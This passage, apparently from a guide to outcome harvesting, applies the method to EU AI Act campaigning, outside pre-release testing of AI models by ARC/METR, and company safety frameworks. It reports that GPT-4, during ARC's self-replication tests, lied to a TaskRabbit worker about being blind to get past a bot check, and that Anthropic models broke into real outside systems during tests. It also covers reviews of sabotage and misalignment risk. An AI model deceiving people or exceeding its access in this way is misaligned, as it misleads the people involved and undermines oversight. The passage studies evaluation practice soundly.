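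For AI governance, the suggested indicators cover uptake and adoption. Uptake means that officials use the work, for example by citing it in a consultation response, inviting its author to give evidence, or asking unprompted for a briefing. Adoption means that the work appears in a decision, for example when a bill includes a definition from a named publication or a clause survives the final round of amendments. Most of these would count as outcomes in a harvest. Uptake is weaker evidence of influence than adoption because officials can cite a paper and then ignore it. Placing a former fellow in government is weaker still, since the fellow may write the memo on an AI safety decision and the administration may do the opposite of what it recommends.

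Charity staff who have written such reports object to the workload. Supporters of monitoring estimate that it takes about half a day a year, but a group with five funders may have to negotiate five sets of indicators. Funders could agree on a shared set, and they are better placed than grantees to arrange it. Even then, a group that publicly claims credit for a clause may lose the trust of the official who inserted it, and experts would still disagree about which AI rules are good. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has warned that the UK government still lacks ways to measure whether AI oversight works (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*).

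Indicators chosen in advance will miss the unexpected changes that outcome harvesting was designed to find, but they give a donor a record of failed attempts, which a harvest usually lacks. For example, a donor learns much more from a think tank that reports making 20 policy recommendations if it must also report that governments adopted only four of them.

The nearest thing to an outcome harvest comes from the neighbouring field of digital rights litigation. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025) covers six years of grants for lawsuits in Europe, some over government algorithms. In one case the fund supported, a court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that SyRI, a Dutch system for profiling people as fraud risks, violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The fund defines an outcome almost exactly as Wilson-Grau did, and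 for each one it requires a clear change, an explanation of how the funded work contributed, and supporting evidence. It logged 221 outcomes, of which 179 (81%) met this standard. Publishing the number that fell short is good practice. However, the fund's account of its method doesn't mention outside substantiators, so the 81% mainly measures the share of claims with enough documentation to satisfy the funder.

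### How the European AI & Society Fund made its report

The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) covers 16 organisations that started work in 2021 with grants from the Fund, which pools money from philanthropic foundations. They included Access Now, a digital rights group, and EDRi, a network of such groups. The grantees reported in April 2023, before the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act on 14 June. The Fund's staff combined the grantees' accounts, sorted them by the Fund's own objectives and indicators, took the outcome of the vote into account, and published the report in October.

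This resembles the middle of a harvest, with the grantees as change agents and the Fund as harvester. The foundations behind the Fund were probably among the intended users. When the Fund was still called the European AI Fund, it addressed an earlier summary of the same kind to its funding partners.

However, the report lacks many elements of an outcome harvest. The Fund began with its own objectives rather than with questions that a particular user needed to answer. Few of the achievements have dates, and many are outputs or gains in capacity, such as a webinar or a new member of staff. The report quotes no outsider agreeing or disagreeing with a claim. The Fund acknowledges that the groups failed in some respects, such as not winning an outright ban on the use of certain AI systems against migrants, but it records no harm that a grantee may have caused. The Fund also had a stake in the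 findings, which it presented as showing how "a relatively small amount of funding can create substantive change".

The grantees reported in April, two months before the vote, so their reports can't have described how their campaigns affected it. The Fund must have added or updated the claims about the vote later, and it doesn't explain whether it consulted the grantees again to do so.

### One claim as an outcome statement

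The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each adopted a position before negotiating the final law. One of the most disputed provisions concerned remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance by their faces, gait or other bodily features. Police can do this live, by comparing passers-by with a database, or afterwards, by searching recorded footage.

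In a list of positions that the Parliament adopted, the Fund credited Access Now and EDRi with campaigns that had greatly helped to get the ban "across the line". A harvester could use public records to expand this into a full statement:

On 14 June 2023, in Strasbourg, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position on the AI Act that would ban live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with no exception for the police. The position would also ban retrospective identification, except when police are prosecuting a serious crime and have a court's permission. From 2021 to 2023, EDRi's Reclaim Your Face campaign and Access Now's campaign to ban biometric surveillance had pressed members of the Parliament for a complete ban. In May 2022, Reclaim Your Face organisations met the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, and 53 organisations signed an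 open letter. The vote did not change the law, but it committed the Parliament to seek a ban that several member states had said they would not accept.

This is a worked example. No harvester drafted it with the campaigners, and no substantiator has confirmed it.

The change is easy to verify. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists the same prohibitions, and *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) reports that 499 members backed the whole text, with 28 against and 93 abstaining. The sources conflict on the biometric votes. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso give 335 to 235 for the ban, a margin of 100, but EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) gives 94 as the largest margin on any biometric provision. That matches a separate vote, in which members voted 327 to 233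 to reject a passage defending live identification. A harvester should resolve the discrepancy using the Parliament's roll-call records.

### The evidence for the campaigns' influence

The European AI & Society Fund's account includes three claims of different strength about what the campaigns contributed. It says they "played a role in bringing forward discussions" on facial recognition, and in the next sentence it attributes the vote to this ("It resulted in..."). It also quotes EDRi's view that without the wider coalition of campaign groups "there wouldn't be any of the achievements". The evidence could support the first claim and still fall well short of supporting the other two.

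As outside support, the Fund says only that Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the Act, had recognised the campaigns' role "in public events". It gives no date, event or quotation. The closest public record is of a meeting with campaigners that Benifei co-hosted at the Parliament. Greens/EFA's *Biometric mass surveillance in Europe* (2022) dates it to 8 November 2022. In the remarks quoted in Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, Benifei promised to work for "a complete ban in the Parliament" but did not credit the campaigns for this position. An audio recording exists, so a harvester could check whether he said more. Even explicit praise would be modest evidence, because politicians routinely thank the groups whose events they host.

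The other lead member, Dragoș Tudorache, makes a better test because Tudorache seems to have changed position. Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance*, an account of the amendments that members proposed in June 2022, says that a year earlier Tudorache had not thought a ban was the right approach. In May 2022, after meeting the campaigners, Tudorache announced amendments for a wider ban, according to Reclaim Your Face. This would make a good outcome statement of its own because it covers one person, one month and a documented change of view. However, the campaign's account attributes the announcement to Tudorache having heard the views of colleagues from most of the political groups, and only suggests that this reflected the campaign's influence. Both explanations could be true if the campaign had persuaded those colleagues.

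Reclaim Your Face reported that 177 members of the Parliament supported a stronger ban, but only 43 had themselves proposed the amendments in question. The total includes 158 members whom 24 colleagues "represented", in some cases by proposing amendments on behalf of an entire political group. The figure of 177 may be a reasonable forecast of how the groups would vote, but it isn't a count of people the campaign had won over.

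Comparing the campaign's demands with members' amendments would provide stronger evidence. The campaign published five demands, including removing the police exceptions and extending the ban to private companies. Amendments that reproduced its distinctive wording would show that members had used its material, whereas a shared general aim could have come from several other sources.

### Others who pushed for and against the ban

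In October 2021, the Parliament had already passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on facial recognition surveillance, by 377 votes to 248, according to Common Dreams' *'Historic Moment': EU Approves Call for Sweeping Ban on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2021). Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard* presents that vote as the campaign's success too. Italy had also introduced a moratorium on public facial recognition, and Germany's coalition government wanted an EU-wide ban, according to ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022). The EU's data protection authorities had called for a ban as well, in a statement that Patrick Breyer links to. Some of these actors may have influenced the campaigners, or the other way round, so a harvester would need to establish the order of events before crediting anyone with a contribution.

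Reclaim Your Face also launched a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that needed a million signatures. It fell far short, collecting 78,092, according to Pressenza. The petition may still have helped, since campaigners could cite tens of thousands of named supporters when they met members of the Parliament, but only the members could confirm whether the number impressed them.

The main opponent within the Parliament was the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). Shortly before the vote, it proposed to let police use live identification to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and catch certain wanted criminals. Agence Europe reported that this surprised other members because the EPP had already obtained an exception for retrospective identification as part of a compromise. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso quote Benifei complaining that the EPP had broken the pact.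 Some members may therefore have voted to uphold a deal between parties, whatever they thought of the campaign. According to EDRi, the Parliament adopted word for word what its committees had agreed a month earlier, so the committee negotiations are the main place to look for any influence the campaigns had.

Another rival explanation is that too many EPP members were away. Brussels Signal (2023) reports a journalist's suggestion that they were at the funeral of Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister. Based on the published figures, absences are unlikely to have decided the main vote. Of the Parliament's 705 members, 85 did not take part in the final vote. If attendance was about the same throughout the session, the EPP would still have lost the main vote by 335 to 320 with all 85 on its side. But the closest biometric vote had a margin of only 38, so absences could have affected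 that one.

A harvester could ask several people to substantiate the claim. Tudorache could explain why the position changed. The EPP's negotiators would be especially valuable, because they opposed the complete ban and have little reason to flatter the campaigners. Advisers who drafted the committee compromise would know whose text was being considered. Benifei should be asked too, but is closer to a friendly nominee, having co-hosted the campaign's event. Before showing them the campaign's version, the harvester should ask each of them when they or their group decided to support a complete ban and who had persuaded them.

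### What happened to the ban in the final Act

The Parliament's negotiators reached a political deal with the member states in December 2023. The European AI & Society Fund's round-up of reactions, *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, included the words "no full bans" in its heading on biometric identification. A joint analysis, AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), followed in April 2024. Its contributors included staff of EDRi and Access Now, the two groups the Fund had credited for the June vote. They concluded that the Act only partially bans live facial recognition in public and, by setting conditions for some uses, paves the way to legalising them for the first time in the EU. The Act does not ban retrospective identification at all. They also objected that governments could escape the Act's safeguards by invoking national security.

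The final Act's rules on live identification are close to those in the Commission's 2021 draft, which prohibited police from using it in public, with three exceptions. Liberties, a civil liberties group, describes the final ban as limited to law enforcement, "with vast exceptions". Campaigners may therefore have gained little compared with the first draft. They could reply that the Council wanted even wider exceptions and that their pressure prevented a worse outcome. That may be true, but it depends on what the Council would have obtained without the campaigns.

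Other biometric provisions may be better candidates for a lasting outcome, though a harvester who looked only at the most famous vote would miss them. The Parliament added bans on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and on scraping images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Both survived at least in part. Biometric Update's *EU ban on high risk AI comes into force* lists scraping among the practices prohibited from 2 February 2025. The joint analysis confirms the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education but criticises the lack of a ban in policing and migration.

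### How a harvest's date changes the record

The Fund published its impact report about four months after the Parliament's vote and two months before the political deal. A harvest of the same campaign with a different end date would read very differently.

| Harvest ends | Latest position on biometric identification | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Parliament calls for a ban in a non-binding resolution | Promising start |
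| October 2023 | Parliament's position bans all live use in public and most retrospective use | Victory |
| April 2024 | Final text partially bans live use and does not ban retrospective use | Partial defeat |

The European AI & Society Fund's later publications reflect the change. Its *Annual report 2023* (2024) still credits grantees with "significant victories", but says the EU had only agreed to "at least partially prohibit" remote biometric identification. Its grants database now lists bringing the debate about prohibitions into the mainstream as one of Access Now's most significant achievements. That may be fair, but it's a different outcome from a ban and much harder to check. The campaign's own assessment, Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*, is harsher and calls the bans "full of holes".

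If a harvester waits for the final law, campaigners may learn too late to adjust their work, and staff who remember the committee negotiations may have left. The harvester can instead put the closing date next to each outcome and note whether the decision is final. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*, held while the Act was still under negotiation, Hidvegi said it was "too soon to tell" what the group's biggest win was.

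When a decision is reversed later, the harvester should leave the original statement alone and write another one:

In December 2023, the European Parliament's negotiators agreed with the member states on a version of the AI Act that lets police use some live biometric identification and does not ban retrospective identification. They gave up much of the position the Parliament had adopted on 14 June 2023.

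The social actor is now the Parliament's negotiating team, and the likely change agents are the governments that wanted wider police powers. Campaigners may have contributed to whatever restrictions survived, but showing this requires separate evidence from that used for the June vote, because different people made the decision. Officials from the member states would be the natural substantiators. According to the European AI & Society Fund, CDT Europe used one of the Fund's grants to bring 35 government officials from 15 member states into a discussion with civil society about the Act. A harvester could ask those officials whether their governments changed any position afterwards.

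## How outside testing before release became a practice at AI companies

Several AI companies now let outsiders test new models before release. Public documents describe this change in enough detail to work through a whole harvest, from the first design decision to the form a substantiator would receive. Like the AI Act case, this is a worked example, and no one has carried out the harvest.

### Setting up the harvest

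Suppose the harvest user is a foundation considering a grant to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The foundation wants to know whether METR's past work changed what AI companies do before a release. METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. According to METR's list of updates, it announced in September 2023 that it would separate from ARC and took its present name that December. METR, under either name, is the change agent, and the companies and governments are the possible social actors.

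Outside testing before release here means that a company gives people it doesn't employ access to an unreleased model so that they can look for dangerous behaviour or measure dangerous abilities. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also separates internal from external red-teaming by who does the testing. The definition counts paid contractors as outsiders, although a contractor who wants more work has a reason to please the company. It excludes prizes for finding faults after release and reviews in which an outsider reads a company's safety report without testing the model.

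By this definition, OpenAI had adopted the practice by February 2022. That month it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, an image generator it had not yet released, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Ahmad and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, also date the start of the company's external red-teaming to DALL-E 2. They mention earlier risk assessments for the models GPT-3 and Codex, but only as groundwork.

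The best-known case of outside testing before release is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI launched in March 2023. A harvester who started with GPT-4 might credit ARC with introducing a practice that OpenAI had already used on another product.

### Four outcome statements

The evidence for the first statement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023):

Between August 2022 and March 2023, OpenAI let outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it. The experts included ARC staff, who built and ran a set-up to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

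OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, law and education. ARC's staff connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. They investigated whether this program, given a cloud server and a small amount of money, could make more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. They found that the versions they tested were ineffective at this. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a test meant to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

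The second statement concerns a public promise, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023):

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI committed in Washington on 21 July 2023 to internal and external red-teaming of major new models. The White House contributed by pressing the companies for commitments and publishing them. ARC may have contributed by showing four months earlier how an outsider could test a model for self-replication.

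Most of the companies already did internal red-teaming, but this was the first time they had all committed to letting outsiders test their systems before release, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, told reporters that "we pushed to move so quickly" because of the technology's pace. Reed's statement is direct evidence that the White House contributed, but it is the White House's own account.

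ARC's contribution is harder to establish. The commitments list five kinds of risk for red-teamers to examine, including the capacity of models to copy themselves or "self-replicate". That resembles ARC's test, but the idea of self-replicating software is decades old, and the commitments don't mention the other half of the test, acquiring resources. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) may also have influenced the commitments. It appeared in May, between the GPT-4 release and the commitments, and called for testing models for dangerous capabilities, including by outsiders. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, was a co-author. Only the people who drafted the commitments could say whether they used either source.

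The commitments also covered fewer models than the headlines suggested. They applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company didn't have to arrange outside testing for a model that only matched GPT-4. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a version from that September, instead compares a new model with the signing company's own most advanced one. This extended the commitments to companies behind the leaders, whose next model might be their best yet but still less powerful than GPT-4.

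The third statement comes from a report in Japanese by 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*:

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. It also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. METR may have contributed to this change through the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that it had published since October 2025.

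In a harvest of METR's work, METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is an output, because METR wrote it. The outcome is Anthropic's decision to grant more access. That decision only partly fits the definition of outside testing before release, because reading internal records isn't the same as testing an unreleased model.

METR's contribution to this decision is plausible, partly because it had publicly argued for more disclosure. It published its views on what companies should share about risks in June 2025, and on the access that investigators of AI incidents might need in July 2026. But Anthropic had other reasons to disclose more. Its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and it disclosed the first of these incidents that month. A harvester would need to ask Anthropic's managers when they began discussing the new terms.

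The fourth statement is about a law:

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

This statement doesn't yet describe how METR contributed, so it can't count as an outcome of METR's work. METR's list of updates includes comments to several federal bodies and written testimony to the US Senate, but nothing on Illinois. Unless a legislator or drafter in Illinois says that METR's work influenced the law, the harvester should leave the statement out of the results, even if including it would suit the foundation's interests.

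### Federal rules that came and went

The harvest should also consider the US government's actions after the July 2023 commitments. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the federal government. The order did not require outsiders to run the tests. Its definition of red-teaming covers work done "in collaboration with developers of AI", and it also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines (Ahmad et al.). The Commerce Department then proposed a reporting rule, and METR commented on it in October 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

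Outside testing continued anyway. In 2026 METR published summaries of pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and of several Anthropic models. So the companies had reasons to continue that didn't depend on the order, though by then they also faced state and European laws.

Government testers can also claim to have influenced this practice. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that the institute's British counterpart has tested Claude Mythos 5. These would be outcomes of the institutes' work, and a harvester should record each agreement separately, with its date and the models it covered. They would belong in METR's harvest only if officials had used METR's methods or advice when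 they negotiated access.

### Why OpenAI let outsiders test GPT-4

OpenAI might have used outside testers for several reasons unrelated to ARC. A harvester could weigh these with process tracing, a political science method for explaining a single case. The harvester would list the rival explanations, work out what evidence each should have left, and look for that evidence.

Two kinds of test are particularly useful. In a hoop test, the evaluator looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. For example, if ARC influenced a decision at OpenAI, ARC must have been in contact with OpenAI beforehand. Failing this test nearly rules out the claim, but passing it adds little support because many people were in contact with OpenAI. In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false, such as an email in which an OpenAI manager adopts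 ARC's proposal. Finding such an email would strongly support the claim, but not finding one would weaken the claim only slightly, because most decisions leave no such record.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. The hoop evidence would exist in 95% of cases if the claim were true and 60% if it were false. The smoking gun would turn up in 20% of cases if the claim were true and 1% if it were false.

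| Test (invented rates) | Chance the claim is true if the evidence is found | Chance if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking-gun test | 95% | 45% |

The GPT-4 statement contains two claims. The first is that ARC led OpenAI to use outside testers at all. For this to be true, the two must have discussed outside testing before February 2022, when OpenAI recruited the DALL-E 2 testers. No public record shows that they did, so the claim does badly on this hoop test, although they may have discussed it privately. The second, narrower claim is that ARC contributed the test of self-replication. This claim easily passes its hoop test, because OpenAI gave ARC early access to the model for this purpose. OpenAI's own account of ARC's experiments is also close to smoking-gun evidence that ARC ran them, though it doesn't show who thought of them first.

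| Rival explanation | Hoop test | Result | Smoking gun to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older security practice | OpenAI knew and used security methods | Passes | A plan copied from a security exercise |
| Fear of scandal | Testers looked for embarrassing outputs | Passes | Minutes giving bad publicity as the reason |
| Legal exposure | Lawyers advised on the decision | Unknown | A legal memo recommending outside testers |
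| Government pressure | Officials had asked by August 2022 | No public trace | A dated request from an official |
| Staff moving between organisations | OpenAI and ARC had people in common | Passes | An invitation sent through a former colleague |

Security practice is the best-documented explanation for outside testing. Red-teaming was an established exercise in computer security long before anyone applied it to language models, and OpenAI hired outside security experts for part of the GPT-4 work. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* takes its definition of red-teaming from Brundage and colleagues' *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which describes testers who "adopt an attacker's mindset and methods". That paper was a work of AI policy, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, was head of policy research at OpenAI when the company tested DALL-E 2. People working on AI policy may therefore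 have carried red-teaming from computer security into AI safety research, so the two fields are not cleanly separate explanations.

Fear of scandal explains much of the testing, but it doesn't explain ARC's part very well. OpenAI's testers looked for hate speech, biased answers and advice on committing crimes, all of which could embarrass the company. Ahmad and colleagues also value outside testers for reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest", which is partly a concern about reputation. But few customers in early 2023 would have worried about a chatbot copying itself to a server, and a company concerned only with its image would have had little reason to publish the story of the deceived TaskRabbit worker.

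The evidence on legal exposure is thin and mixed. Outside testing can reduce legal risk, but it can also create it, because testers see confidential technology. Ahmad and colleagues advise that internal teams may be more suitable where intellectual property or legal considerations make outside testing impractical.

The best-known US government pressure came too late to explain the outside testing of GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting testers in August 2022, eleven months before the White House commitments and fourteen months before the executive order. Earlier pressure could have contributed, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, but a harvester would need a document or witness connecting it to OpenAI's decision.

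Movement of staff is the explanation that most needs checking by interview. Christiano and Beth Barnes, who led ARC's evaluations team, had both worked at OpenAI, and the GPT-4 report cites OpenAI papers that each of them co-wrote. They knew the people who could grant access. This is compatible with the claim that ARC contributed, and may explain how it was able to and why another group with an equally good test might not have been given access. These ties also make ARC a less independent tester than its separate name suggests.

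Publication dates also limit what two pieces of research could have caused. Ganguli and colleagues' *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its language models. OpenAI cites the paper, which could have influenced its methods. But the paper is unlikely to have started the practice, because it first appeared in August 2022, the month OpenAI started recruiting and six months after the DALL-E 2 tests. At least eight of its authors had also co-written OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in 2020, so Anthropic may instead have adopted some shared habits from OpenAI. Shevlane and colleagues published two months after GPT-4's release, so their paper cannot have caused the GPT-4 tests, though it could have influenced the July commitments.

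Most likely, OpenAI took outside testing from computer security, partly through its own policy researchers, and ARC, METR's predecessor, later added one specialised test. For the foundation, this supports a grant to develop new kinds of test more than it supports the claim that ARC persuaded OpenAI to admit outsiders in the first place.

### The form a substantiator would receive

The form for the GPT-4 statement could have two parts. The substantiator would answer the first part before seeing the harvester's version, as in the AI Act case.

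Part one:

1. When did OpenAI decide to let outsiders test GPT-4, and who proposed it?
2. Who first suggested testing whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources?

Part two, which begins with the full outcome statement:

3. Is the description of what OpenAI did accurate? (Fully agree, partly agree, disagree, don't know.) Please correct any errors.
4. Is the description of ARC's contribution accurate? (Same choices.) Please correct any errors.
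5. Who or what else influenced the decision?
6. Did any of ARC's findings change the model, its safeguards or its release date? If so, how?
7. Have you ever worked for, funded or received money from OpenAI, ARC or METR?
8. May we publish your name and answers? Can you point us to a document that supports them?

"Don't know" is an addition to the guide's three choices. Without it, people who can answer question 3 but not question 4 might tick "agree".

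The best substantiators would be the OpenAI staff who organised the testing. Lama Ahmad and Sandhini Agarwal, who are listed first on the company's red-teaming paper, are obvious people to ask, as is Brundage, who has since left OpenAI and may feel freer to talk. They are independent of ARC but have an interest in making OpenAI look careful. That bias matters more for question 6 than for question 2, because OpenAI gains little from exaggerating anyone's role in giving it an idea.

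OpenAI thanked about 40 outside testers by name. They could confirm dates and access, but a chemist who spent weeks asking GPT-4 about toxic compounds, for example, probably never learned why ARC was invited. Christiano and Barnes know the most about ARC's side and should help draft the statement, but they can't substantiate it. Anyone who signed a confidentiality agreement may have to decline to answer, and the harvester should report these refusals separately from people who didn't reply.

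### Announcing a test, running it and acting on it

A company can promise outside testing, carry it out, or change a release because of what the testers found. A harvest that treats these as the same outcome will overstate its results. The July 2023 commitments are evidence only of a promise, and the GPT-4 statement is evidence of testing.

DALL-E 2 is the clearest early case of outside testing changing a release. Testers found they could get around the filters against sexually explicit images by asking for things that look similar, which Ahmad and colleagues call "visual synonyms". OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before deploying the system. This is the company's own account, but it describes the flaw and the response specifically enough that one of the 23 testers could confirm it.

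The evidence that outside testers influenced GPT-4 is mixed. OpenAI used prompts written by its red-teamers to train the model to refuse harmful requests, so outsiders did influence the product. But ARC, which also tested GPT-4, couldn't fine-tune it, meaning train it further to bring out particular skills, and never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improved on some of the earlier versions' limitations. It also wrote that ARC would need to run more experiments, with the final model and ARC's own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement". OpenAI released GPT-4 without those experiments. Its own staff had tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

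ARC's result was reassuring, so nobody learned whether an alarming one would have stopped the launch. The case is therefore not evidence that ARC had any power over the release.

### What outsiders could see and change in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 METR's testing was more regular, but often short. In June, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. Based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

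METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). It based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member, and ran only a few tests itself. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. An evaluation like this is better than none, but describing it as independent requires explaining Anthropic's role.

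METR also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models were safe. The first review accompanied *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

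METR's publishing terms varied a great deal, even within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that predated the October access deal. METR had fuller access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

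| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Company data and ten business days of model access | Could edit; METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Research acceleration assessment, 5 November | Extensive internal data | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

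The October review was the least redacted of the three, but it also had the least to redact, so redactions alone don't show how freely METR could report. When METR had fuller access, it could share its main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That may well be a good reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on points they might otherwise have checked. METR did at least secure the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

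Some of METR's findings were unwelcome. Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's own early-warning thresholds. These disagreements are some evidence that METR isn't simply an agreeable nominee of the kind that weakened the Oxfam Novib checks.

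The visible consequences were mostly changes to documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the public text to follow the second. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and again expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Each revision could become a checkable outcome statement, since a harvester can compare the two texts, but it would be a much smaller change than a delayed launch.

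In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. While gathering records to share with METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic reported that it then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. METR's contribution to finding the fourth case was probably unplanned and came from the preparation for its review, so a harvester who asked only about METR's findings would miss it.

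The same episode shows that outside help with testing can do harm, which the harvester should also record. All four break-ins happened in tests built by one evaluation partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The law also has rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the auditor's report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. California and New York have no such audit requirement.

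According to Wilson Sonsini, these terms require the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of material it has published. This improves on voluntary testing, in which METR depends on the company's goodwill to see the evidence.

But auditing a developer is different from testing its model. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks, and reports on compliance with recommendations. Skadden describes the scope more broadly, as the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. On either reading, an auditor could give a company a good report without running any tests on an unreleased model, if the company's framework didn't call for them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a separate duty to disclose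 how far outside evaluators took part in risk assessments. This duty doesn't require companies to use outside evaluators, though it may embarrass those that don't.

METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The foundation therefore shouldn't assume that METR will do the Illinois audits or that its past evaluations were equivalent to them.

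The Illinois statement records a legal requirement for audits, but no auditor has carried one out yet. A harvester could date it to July 2026 and return after the first audits to ask whether they led any developer to change its testing.

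## How company safety frameworks spread, entered law and were revised

The Illinois auditors will check AI companies against safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy linking levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. By then California, New York and the EU had adopted rules that call for such frameworks.

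A harvester would treat this as a chain of outcomes, each helping to cause the next. The evidence is much better for some links than for others. This is again a worked example from public records, not a harvest that anyone has carried out.

### Anthropic's first policy and the proposal behind it

The chain starts with this outcome:

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and implicitly promised to pause training more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, contributed the general approach and advised on testing what models can do autonomously.

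METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out the proposal that influenced Anthropic's policy, although it came out a week after that policy. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework "which inspired our approach". This is the best evidence of contribution in the chain because the organisation that made the decision wrote it at the time.

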